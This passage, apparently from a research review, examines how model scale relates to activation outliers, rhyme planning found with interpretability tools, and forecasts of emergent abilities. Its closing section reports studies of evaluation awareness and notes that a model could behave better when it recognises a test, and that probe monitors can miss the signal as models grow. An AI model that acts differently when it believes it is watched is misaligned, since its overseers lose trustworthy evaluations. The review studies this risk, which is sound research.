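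With Dettmers's help, they applied the original definition of an outlier and found no outlier dimensions in any of the 6-billion-parameter variants or fully trained models. Following the original procedure, they then lowered the magnitude cut-off to 4.2, at which their smallest model, with 410 million parameters, had exactly one outlier dimension. The fully trained 6-billion-parameter model still had none. A variant of the same size, trained with fp16 and a weight decay of 0.01, had six, affecting 66% of layers and 68% of positions. So at a fixed size, changing the training recipe alone raised the count from zero to six, the same number that Dettmers and colleagues found in GPT-J.

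When the cut-off was instead four standard deviations above the mean, the 410-million-parameter model had 55 outlier dimensions and the fully trained 6-billion-parameter model had seven. Ahmadian and colleagues found that none of these counts was clearly related to the damage from quantization. Failing to find outliers under the original definition is therefore weaker evidence than the 52-billion-parameter model's scores.

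### Changing the architecture and the optimizer

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, replaced the cut-offs with a continuous measure. They calculate the root-mean-square activation sⱼ of each of a layer's d dimensions and then take the kurtosis:

K = mean(sⱼ⁴) / (mean(sⱼ²))²

K is 1 if all dimensions are equally large and approaches d if one is much larger than the others. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, six dimensions of size 40 among others of size 1 give a K of about 336. Multiplying every activation by ten leaves K unchanged, which avoids the problem with a fixed magnitude threshold. But a wider layer can reach a higher K, so comparisons across model sizes still need care.

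Standard transformers rescale the activation vector before each attention and feed-forward block, a step called normalization. He and colleagues removed this step. To keep training stable, they reduced how much each block adds to the vector and normalized the attention heads' queries and keys. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without these changes. K averaged more than 600 across layers in the standard model but stayed below 10 in the altered one, and both models had the same loss.

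Those two models were trained on only 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, so larger outliers might have formed with more training. In a longer test, using 1.2-billion-parameter models and about 90 billion tokens, K stayed at least ten times lower in the altered model throughout training.

The optimizer also matters. Adam, the usual choice, adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, which favours growth along individual dimensions. He and colleagues compared it with SOAP, which applies the same idea after rotating the parameters into different coordinates. In a standard 125-million-parameter model trained with Adam, 8-bit quantization raised perplexity from 15.4 to about 59. With SOAP, it rose only from 14.8 to 16.4. So quantization can severely degrade a model about one-fiftieth of the claimed threshold size, and using a different optimizer largely prevents this damage.

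*Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) also found outliers in models well below 6.7 billion parameters, and early in pretraining. The researchers penalised these outliers during training and produced a 1-billion-parameter model that performed almost as well in 4-bit arithmetic as a 16-bit model.

### Rotating the outliers away

*QuaRot* (2024) removes outliers from finished models without changing their output. If R is a rotation and Rᵀ reverses it, then for activations X and weights W,

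(XR)(RᵀW) = XW

The model computes the same result, but each large value is now spread over many dimensions. A single value of 60 in a vector of 4,096 numbers becomes about 0.94 in each dimension.

In the removal test, zeroing an outlier dimension destroys something the model needs, but the model could also work with that quantity spread across several dimensions. The model depends on a direction in activation space, and the outlier appears because training happened to align that direction with one coordinate. The number of outlier dimensions could therefore jump between two models that do much the same computation.

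### Preventing outliers in larger and longer runs

More recent studies have prevented outliers in models trained on far more data. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced Adam with the Muon optimizer for most parameters, used a single scale in each normalization layer instead of one per dimension, and added a learned matrix that spreads out large values from the embeddings. They measured outliers with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve. After 100 billion tokens, it was 1,819 with the standard recipe, 1,575 with Muon alone and 0.04 with all three changes. The standard recipe and the one with all three changes scored almost the same in 16-bit precision (41.5 and 41.4), so the outliers were not necessary for good performance.

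The new recipe still prevented outliers over a trillion tokens of training. In 4-bit precision, the resulting model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, against 26.5 for one trained with Adam. But Park and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model size, 1.4 billion parameters.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept the Adam-type optimizer but changed the attention heads. They multiplied each head's output by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token, so a head can contribute almost nothing when its output isn't useful. In a model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for any one token, the gates cut the largest activation, averaged across layers, from 1,053 to 94. They also lowered the loss slightly.

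This measure includes massive activations, which are very large values at a few tokens, often the first. These differ from outliers that recur in the same dimensions at most positions, so the result doesn't directly test the 2022 definition. A peak of 94 is still far above the original cut-off of 6.

Both studies also cast doubt on the common explanation that attention sinks produce large activations. Attention heads often put much of their attention on the first token regardless of its content, a pattern called an attention sink. Park and colleagues found attention sinks in their model that had no outliers. In one of Qiu and colleagues' variants, the largest activation fell to 125 while 30% of attention still went to the first token.

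Longer training may make outliers larger at a given model size. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) compared three vision models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and found larger outliers in those with more extensive pretraining. They attribute the growth to prolonged training with an Adam-type optimizer, and reduced the outliers by penalising the largest singular values of the weight matrices during fine-tuning. But the three models differ in more than training length, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. The paper also cites Dettmers and colleagues for outliers up to 150,000 times the typical size, but Dettmers and colleagues gave that number as the count of outlier values in a sequence of 2,048 tokens.

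Outliers remain a practical problem in models trained the usual way. *OffQ* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantization is unreliable even with the best rotation methods and proposes turning outliers into offsets that the quantized format can absorb.

### What survives of the 2022 claim

Activation outliers are real, and removing them from an ordinary model severely damages it. However, the evidence does not support a fixed threshold at 6.7 billion parameters, because extreme outliers occur in much smaller models and suitable training choices greatly reduce them in larger ones.

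Outliers might still spread abruptly under one particular training recipe, such as the one Meta used in its early models. Testing this would require using that recipe to train models at several sizes between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, with a few seeds for each size, and measuring their outliers with a continuous score, which none of these studies did.

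## Planning ahead for a rhyme: studies that disagree about size

An activation outlier is an unusually large value, so researchers can look for one in any model. Planning is harder to identify because it depends on how a model uses its activations. Researchers testing open models have variously reported planning from 1 billion parameters, reliable planning only at 14 billion, a plan at the line break only at 27 billion, or no such plan in any model they tested. Much of the disagreement comes from what they count as planning and how they look for it.

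### A plan at the line break

A model could write the second line of a couplet by improvising, looking for a rhyme only at the end, or by planning, choosing a rhyme word first and then writing a line that leads up to it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, recounts the first evidence of planned rhymes, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered with a line ending in "rabbit". Using a transcoder with 30 million features, they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

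They then suppressed those features and added one for "green". This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The rest of the line changed too. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model dropped its comparison to a starving animal and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

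Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some plans or the model doesn't always make one. Outsiders can't check which, because neither the model nor the transcoder is public. The study also covers only one model, so it can't show how planning depends on size. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, note that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse activations on the last word of the first line. In most open models, that is where the rhyme can be changed.

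### Changing the rhyme from the last word

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, including versions with and without instruction tuning. They chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as those that rhyme with "night", and collected 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these lines per group to calculate the average difference in activations between two groups. They multiplied this difference by 1.5 and added it to the activation of a single token, at whichever layer and position worked best. They then sampled a second line 50 times for each of the 20 remaining first lines.

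Steering on the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct one did without steering. Steering worked much less well in the models that were worst at rhyming, such as the base version of Gemma-3-1B. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

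An improvising model might also respond to this steering. If it attends to the end of the first line when choosing a rhyme, changing the activations there will change the information it uses. Maar and colleagues therefore distinguish forward planning, in which an early representation causes a later word, from backward planning, in which that representation also shapes the words in between.

The test for backward planning used second lines that a model had written. The first line and the final word were deleted, and the model was asked to finish what was left. If the second line had been leading up to a rhyme, the model should often supply a word from the right rhyme group without seeing the first line. Every model did so more often than chance. Lines steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme nearly as often as unsteered lines led to the original one, even though the first line's subject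 had not changed. This is evidence against the explanation that the model was relying on the subject alone, since a poem about the moon tends to end in words like "night" whether or not it rhymes.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen used a similar pair of definitions but found little backward planning in couplets. They gave 985 first lines to Qwen3 models and used transcoders to find features at the end of each line that represent its rhyming sound. To steer the models toward a different rhyme, they reversed those features and amplified the features of another sound. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time without steering and produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time with it, so the features cause a later rhyme.

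They then removed the last word from both the steered and the original second lines and had the model complete each one while still steering towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for that rhyme when it wrote the steered line, that line should have been easier to complete with it. The model produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases.

The circuits they traced look more like improvisation. Near the end of the second line, features that signal an approaching line end make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme from there. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word activated slightly earlier, for example before the phrase "in the night". Steering on such features in children's stories sometimes made the models write a whole phrase that fitted the word, and larger models did this more often.

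These results may be compatible. Maar and colleagues' test counts a line as prepared even if the preparation started only a word or two before the end. Once a model has written "in the", "night" is a likely next word whatever came before. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, which may have left less for the second line to contribute. A Qwen3 model could therefore choose its last few words to suit a rhyme without composing the whole line around it.

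### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The 14-billion-parameter threshold in Hanna and Ameisen's work comes from a simpler task. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", a model has to take account of the word "accountant" before writing it. All five Qwen3 models they tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, chose "a" in more than 80% of cases that required it. Only the largest did as well on "an". The two smallest always wrote "a", and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between.

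The smaller models often represented the upcoming word internally. On a related task about how many dogs remained, they calculated the number correctly but wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also had parts of the mechanism. They contained features for the planned noun, and setting these to zero made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while amplifying random features did not help. These models had far fewer active planning features when they failed than when they succeeded, whereas the 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases.

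Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" feature raises the logit of "an" directly, without planning. Intervening on the feature had a much weaker effect when they froze all the other features, so most of its influence must pass through intermediate features, such as those for choosing an article.

Maar and colleagues studied the same choice of article in answers to questions, and found that steering changed it in all 23 models. For example, steering a model from "an eye" towards "a heart" made "a" more common before the model had written the noun. But their prompts were easier. Each began with two worked examples, one containing "a bicycle" and the other "an airplane", whereas the prompt that Hanna and Ameisen use to illustrate their task has only one, which contains "a". Maar and colleagues also kept only questions that at least two of three fairly small models could answer.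 They looked for a shift in how often each article appeared, while the 14-billion-parameter threshold is based on a model being right most of the time. These differences in prompts and scoring may explain some of the gap between 1 and 14 billion parameters.

### Information at the line break and its use

Ma and Rui used both probes and patching on the same models, and their results show how much the two methods can disagree. They asked each model to complete 1,200 couplets and trained linear probes on 1,000 of them to predict the rhyme word the model would write. To test whether the line break was special, they subtracted the accuracy of a probe trained on the first token of the second line from the accuracy of the probe trained on the line break. As a control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text, where the probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word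 frequencies.

In Gemma 3, the largest advantage of the line break at any layer grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, this advantage was indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest ones. As measured by probes, planning information increases with model size in all three families.

Patching gives a different result. The table lists the models from smallest to largest and shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui patched one position at every layer.

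| Family | Parameters (billions) | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 1%, 15%, 42%, 53%, 63%, 76% | 7%, 2%, 7%, 2%, 7%, 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 37%, 78%, 90%, 85% | 1%, 0%, 0%, 67% |
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 59%, 87%, 79%, 75% | 2%, 0%, 0%, 2% |

The effect of the last word rises steadily with size in Qwen3 and levels off early in the other two families. The line break matters a lot in one model and hardly at all in the other thirteen. Ma and Rui write that only Gemma-3-27B has an interval that excludes zero, but the 7% figures for Qwen3 have intervals of 3% to 14%, which also exclude zero. A model that rhymes poorly may produce the other rhyme by chance, so an effect this small means little without knowing how often unpatched runs produce that rhyme.

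The last-word column also shows which negative results are informative. Patching the last word of Qwen3-0.6B changed only 1% of rhymes, so the test could hardly have detected a plan anywhere in that model. The same patch changed 90% of rhymes in Gemma-3-12B. Because that model rhymes and responds to patching, its 0% at the line break is informative.

Llama-3.1-70B seems to have rhyme information at the line break that it doesn't use there. Ma and Rui point out that this could happen if attention heads copy the rhyme word to the line break and no later computation uses that copy.

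Jacopin found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. The test used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line. The activations at the following line break differed measurably between the two poems, so they contained information about that word. But when Jacopin replaced these activations at every layer with those from the other poem, only 11 of 1,260 generated lines switched to the other rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%.

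Jacopin also tried to repeat the Anthropic steering experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public transcoders. In one version, the models wrote 8,640 complete lines, each after steering at the line break. With one of the transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, the added word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, but the steering's influence ended after a word or so and did not affect the rhyme at the end.

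Steering seemed at first to raise the number of lines ending in the new rhyme from 21 to 38, but many of these lines had repeated the added word. When Jacopin excluded lines in which that word appeared before the end, the count fell from 20 without steering to 4 with it. Jacopin describes the line-break plan as "not recovered" in these models but does not say that it doesn't exist.

### The size that each test gives

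The table lists the smallest model that passes each of these tests.

| Evidence of planning | Smallest model, in parameters | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the last word changes the next rhyme | 1 billion | Maar and colleagues |
| Steering towards a different answer changes the article before it | 1 billion | Maar and colleagues |
| Features for a planned noun help to produce "an", though unreliably | 4 billion | Hanna and Ameisen |
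| The model chooses "an" correctly in over 80% of cases | 14 billion | Hanna and Ameisen |
| A probe predicts the rhyme better at the line break than just after it | 1 billion in Gemma 3, above 8 billion in Qwen3 and Llama 3 | Ma and Rui |
| Steering at the line break has a pronounced effect on the rhyme | 9 billion in Gemma 2, 27 billion in Gemma 3, none in Qwen3 or Llama 3 | Maar and colleagues |
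| Patching at the line break changes the rhyme | 27 billion in Gemma 3, none in Qwen3 or Llama 3 | Ma and Rui |

For Qwen3 alone, some studies find planning at about 1 billion parameters, while others don't find it at any size up to 32 billion. They tested the same released models, so differences in training can't explain the disagreement.

None of these tests is quite the one that Claude 3.5 Haiku passed, because Lindsey and colleagues steered towards one particular word and most of the later studies steered towards any word with the right sound. Maar and colleagues did test particular words, steering two models at the line break to try to make them end a line with "night" instead of "light", or the reverse. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may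 emerge with size, but two models from different families are weak evidence of a trend.

### Whether the line-break plan appears at a particular size

The jump from 0% to 67% in Gemma 3 looks the most like a sudden appearance of all these results, but a model doesn't need 27 billion parameters to plan at the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer Gemma 2 9B at the line break, even though it is smaller than Gemma-3-12B, in which Ma and Rui found no effect. If Jacopin's negative result for Gemma 2 2B is also right, the change happens between 2.6 and 9 billion parameters in Gemma 2 and between 12 and 27 billion in Gemma 3. These ranges don't overlap, so the two families can't have the same parameter threshold.

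One weakness in this argument is that the Gemma 2 9B result comes from steering and the other two from patching. Ma and Rui used both methods on Gemma-3-27B and got consistent results, but steering had a larger effect. It changed 85% to 95% of rhymes at the best layers, while patching a single layer changed at most 63%. Steering might therefore detect a weaker plan in Gemma 2 9B that patching would miss. None of these studies patched the line break in that model.

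Within Gemma 3, the patching results also allow a smooth rise. If we put the upper limit of 4% for the 12-billion-parameter model and the 67% for the 27-billion-parameter model into the logistic curve used earlier, the log-odds rise by 3.89 while the logarithm of model size rises by 0.81:

k = 3.89 / 0.81 ≈ 4.8

transition width = 81^(1/4.8) ≈ 2.5

On this curve, the rate passes 10% at about 15 billion parameters and 90% at about 37 billion, and a model with 20 billion would change its rhyme in about a third of trials. If the rate at 12 billion is 0.4%, the ratio between the 90% and 10% sizes falls from about 2.5 to about 1.8. A true step would also fit the data. Chance differences between training runs and the larger model's additional training text could also have contributed to the difference in rates.

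Testing only five prompt pairs is a further limitation. Each pair used two words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". In the 27-billion-parameter model, patching the best single layer changed between 40% and 90% of rhymes, depending on the pair. When Ma and Rui allowed for this variation, the 95% interval around the 63% average was 48% to 78%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the 100 trials are weak evidence about rhymes outside the five pairs. If the line break mattered for one rhyme pair in five, a random selection of five pairs would include none of them 33% of the time.

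Tokenizer differences could also affect the comparison between families. Gemma splits a comma and a line break into two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge them into one. In Gemma, Ma and Rui were therefore patching a separate line-break token two places after the rhyme word. Tokenizer differences can't explain the jump within Gemma 3, whose models share a tokenizer. They probably aren't the main reason for the difference between families either. The example first lines that Maar and colleagues print don't end in a comma, yet steering at the line break still had little effect in Qwen3 and Llama 3.

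### The evidence for a plan in Gemma-3-27B

The doubts about size don't weaken the evidence that Gemma-3-27B uses rhyme information at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, patching the last word of the line had a strong effect in early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. The effect of patching the line break rose at that point and peaked at layer 33. Patching the comma between them had almost no effect at any layer. This suggests that the model moves rhyme information from the last word to the line break partway through the network.

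They then looked for the attention heads that move it, ranking heads by how much they attend from the line break to the rhyme word. Three heads in layers 28 and 30 gave that word at least 95% of their attention. Patching three or fewer heads had almost no effect, but patching the top five together changed 46% of rhymes.

To isolate the route through these heads, Ma and Rui ran a stricter test. They changed only the activations at the rhyme word and recorded what the five heads then sent to the line break. Inserting just those outputs into an otherwise normal run changed 57% of rhymes, which is 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break at the best layer. The same test with randomly chosen heads or feed-forward blocks changed no rhymes. However, the interval around the 90% extends past 100%, because the test used the same five prompt pairs.

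Maar and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the line break with different prompts and a different method, so the result is probably not an accident of those five pairs. They also showed that although the plan at the line break can change the rhyme, the model doesn't depend on it. Gemma-3-27B still rhymed and prepared for its rhymes well when they stopped later tokens from attending to the line break alone or the last word alone. Performance collapsed only when they blocked both. One likely explanation is that heads that normally read from both places put more attention on whichever is still available.

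### Tools that work better on some models than others

A comparison across sizes is fair only if the tool is equally sensitive in every model, which is hard to ensure. Probes have an advantage in wider models because they have more inputs. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, a probe trained on 1,000 couplets has 8,192 inputs. Ma and Rui subtracted the accuracy of a second probe of the same width, which should remove part of this advantage. But the probes also had to predict each model's own rhyme words. A small model that often fails to rhyme produces less predictable words, which could lower the probe's accuracy even if the model stores the first line's sound as well as a larger model does.

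Steering vectors can favour large models too. Maar and colleagues found that calculating the vector from more example lines mostly helped with less capable models. In the most capable ones, a few examples or even a single pair could be enough. If the study had used only a few lines per rhyme, planning would have seemed to emerge at a larger size.

The choice of steering strength can also affect models differently. Jacopin tried eight strengths and found that the best one ranged from 1 to 25, depending on the model, transcoder and rhyme. Jacopin also measured steering vectors of the kind that Maar and colleagues used. The vectors had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying both by 1.5 produces very different changes. Part of this gap may reflect larger activations in Gemma, in which case the changes would be more similar relative to the size of each model's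 activations.

Transcoders vary even more. Jacopin measured how far steering just before the rhyme could raise the probability of a chosen word. This tests the tool, not whether the model plans. In Qwen3-0.6B, steering with one transcoder raised the probability to 0.9%, while steering with another from the same developer reached only 0.00015%, with the same target word and the same rule for choosing the feature. With the better transcoder, choosing a different feature for the same purpose reduced the increase from 33,860-fold to 3.5-fold. Anyone comparing a small model and a large one through two separately trained transcoders could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of size.

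The response does not always grow with model size, even when the transcoders are similar. Qwen3-0.6B responded more strongly than Qwen3-1.7B on both rhymes that Jacopin tested with matched transcoders, though neither model's response was large enough to affect the text.

Some failures to find a mechanism are errors. Jacopin compared two types of transcoder on a Llama model, and one seemed to do nothing because of the way the software ranked features. After a correction, the same transcoder raised the probability of the target word by about 90 percentage points. An error can also make a mechanism seem to exist when it doesn't. Jacopin's earlier code had read activations from the wrong place in Gemma 2 2B and reported three rhyme features as active just before the rhyme. In the correct place, all three had activations of exactly zero.

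Hanna and Ameisen had a milder version of this problem. Qwen3 represents a rhyme through separate features for its vowel and its final consonant, and these features often respond to fragments of words with unusual spellings. Their automatic rule for finding the features was fairly precise but missed many. If the rule missed more features in small models, steering would look weaker in those models whether or not they planned ahead.

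The task can also be too hard for some models. Jacopin could run the patching test only on Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines on the poems the test required, which was too few to tell whether a patch had changed the rhyme.

### Recognising the same mechanism in another model

Even with reliable tools, researchers have to decide when two models have the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that comparing lists of components isn't enough. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, keeping the task the same but varying how common the copied tokens were in the training data.

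The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different connections. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, so the difference doesn't show that the models handle rare tokens in a special way. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Repeated searches on the same kind of token also produced different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds one of many subsets of connections that do the same job.

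To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The same analysis correctly found two mechanisms.

The scoring method can hide this problem. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, while others keep only the connections that the search selected. Keeping every outgoing connection raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and made circuits with different connections look equally complete.

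Makou and colleagues could test a circuit on different inputs because the model stayed the same. Nobody can transfer a circuit from Gemma-3-12B to Gemma-3-27B in this way, because the two models' heads and dimensions don't correspond.

Tigges and colleagues instead compared models by the roles their attention heads play. When a model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names, some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others promote the remaining name. In Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they measured the share of the effect at each step that passes through heads with the expected role. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, even though different heads filled the roles in different models.

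However, the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of attention head that the larger models use to detect repeated names. Heads that make a token less likely once it has appeared work against the correct answer in GPT-2 Small but help in Pythia. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task, so extra components in a large model are not evidence of a new mechanism. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms, and writing a couplet is probably one of those harder tasks.

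Researchers have so far identified different steps of rhyme planning in different models. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B carry rhyme information to the line break. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads that read this information while the model writes the second line. Patching those two heads recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the logits in four examples. To find out whether the two models share a mechanism, researchers would have to look for heads that read the rhyme information in Gemma-3-27B and heads that carry it to the line break in Gemma 2 9B.

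Some evidence suggests that other models keep the rhyme in a different place. Maar and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as sparse features, much as transcoders do for feed-forward blocks. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" was also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, which completes the rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B did not respond to the line break. Maar and colleagues suggest that models share the general mechanism but differ in which positions they use. If so, the change in Gemma 3 between 12 and 27 billion parameters may reflect a change in where the model keeps the rhyme rather than the first appearance of planning.

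## Predicting a transition before it is reached

Researchers can locate the size at which a mechanism appears only once models exist on both sides of it. If a mechanism appeared at 20 billion parameters in every model, forecasters wouldn't need to look for it in smaller models, and developers could prepare for it before training a larger one. But to predict the next threshold, forecasters have to work from models that don't yet have the mechanism.

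### Fine-tuning small models to find where an ability will appear

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, made the most direct attempt at this, though for abilities and not mechanisms. They took models that score at chance on a task and tried to predict the pretraining loss at which better models would begin to succeed. They describe accuracy as

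accuracy = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

where L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the slope and E is the loss at which the ability appears. Fine-tuning on the task raises E, so weaker models succeed, and more examples raise it further. Snell and colleagues describe this shift as

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. They measure E for several values of D, then extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

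They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and held out the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. The remaining checkpoints were enough to predict a transition at 4.3 times their training compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on a grammaticality test and 1.9 times on an everyday reasoning test. The GSM8K figure is slightly generous because it is based on the earliest successful prediction, even though a later attempt with more data failed.

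An error of 0.1 in loss can also mean a large error in predicted model size. In a separate test, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which even the 70-billion-parameter model scored only 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 below that model's, which they estimated would require 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. If loss follows a typical power law, lowering it by the first 0.1 would take about 2.5 times as many parameters. Llama 2 has no model above 70 billion parameters, so nobody can check the forecast.

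This method would be hard to use to predict when a mechanism will appear, because fine-tuning might itself create the mechanism. Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning brings out latent abilities or speeds up a change inside the model. They also warn that the method may not transfer to distilled models or to tasks that combine many skills.

### Why benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate

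Prediction is easier once models are clearly above chance. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, C is training compute, and A and α are constants. They used runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points, though it was 5.6 points on GSM8K. But they fitted the curve only to runs at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. A forecaster whose models were all at chance would have had nothing to fit.

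OpenAI extrapolated much further with GPT-4, predicting its success rate on programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Snell and colleagues class this too as a prediction made after the ability had appeared. PassUntil, which detects very rare successes, can make predictions from models with lower scores, but its best forecast was for a model only 1.6 times the size of the largest one used in the fit.

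Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because converting the right answer's log-probability into accuracy weakens its relationship with training compute. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on each question followed compute, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Switching to accuracy weakened the relationship again.

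The cause is the probability that models give to wrong answers. A model that gives the right option 40% answers correctly if the other 60% is spread evenly over three wrong options, but wrongly if it is all on one of them. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of the strongest wrong option as well as that of the right one. Averaging over questions doesn't cancel out the variation in how probability is spread over the wrong options. The Brier score doesn't fix this, since it also depends on the wrong options. A forecast of how often patching switches a rhyme would have the same difficulty, because the outcome depends on the logits of both rhymes.

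One way to try to predict a transition is to extrapolate a proxy that changes more smoothly than downstream performance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fits such measures to early checkpoints and extrapolates them to about four times the compute in pretraining and nearly twice in post-training. The average post-training error was 3.8% of the measure's range. These forecasts stay within one training run, so they don't test whether a larger model would behave differently.

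Many benchmark trends are too irregular to extrapolate. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance closely followed a simple function of pretraining loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, performance got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to classify.

The trend also depended on details that a forecaster might overlook. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets looked better for a question-answering task. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one group's models but improved steadily in another's. Lourie and colleagues sorted finished curves by shape and held out no models, so the 39% isn't a success rate for forecasts. A forecast could still be partly right for an irregular curve, or wrong for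 a smooth curve that bends after the last measured point.

### Evaluation awareness across model sizes

At least one internal signal has a published scaling law. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, which matters because a model could behave better when it recognises a test. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used probes to measure the signal for this ability in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that the signal grows as a power law in model size and suggest using this to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models.

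Their score is based on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and the study plots the distance from 0.5 at each model's best layer. This distance can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must eventually fail. Choosing the best layer also favours deeper models, which have more layers to choose from. More importantly, the researchers described a trend but didn't hold out any models to test its predictions. They also excluded the Qwen models from the main analysis because they suspected contamination, and an appendix shows that those models don't follow the trend.

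Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same test with more sizes per family.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Highest AUROC at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |

A forecaster who had seen only the three smallest Qwen models would probably have predicted a score of about 0.8 or more for the next one, but it had the lowest score in the family. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the test, though they can't rule out subtler contamination. Manek did not retest the families behind the original power law, so the trend may still hold in some of them, but it isn't universal.

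In Qwen 2.5, the best layer also moved, from almost the end of the network at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to the first few layers at 14 and 32 billion. A monitor tuned on a late layer of the small models might miss the signal in the large ones.

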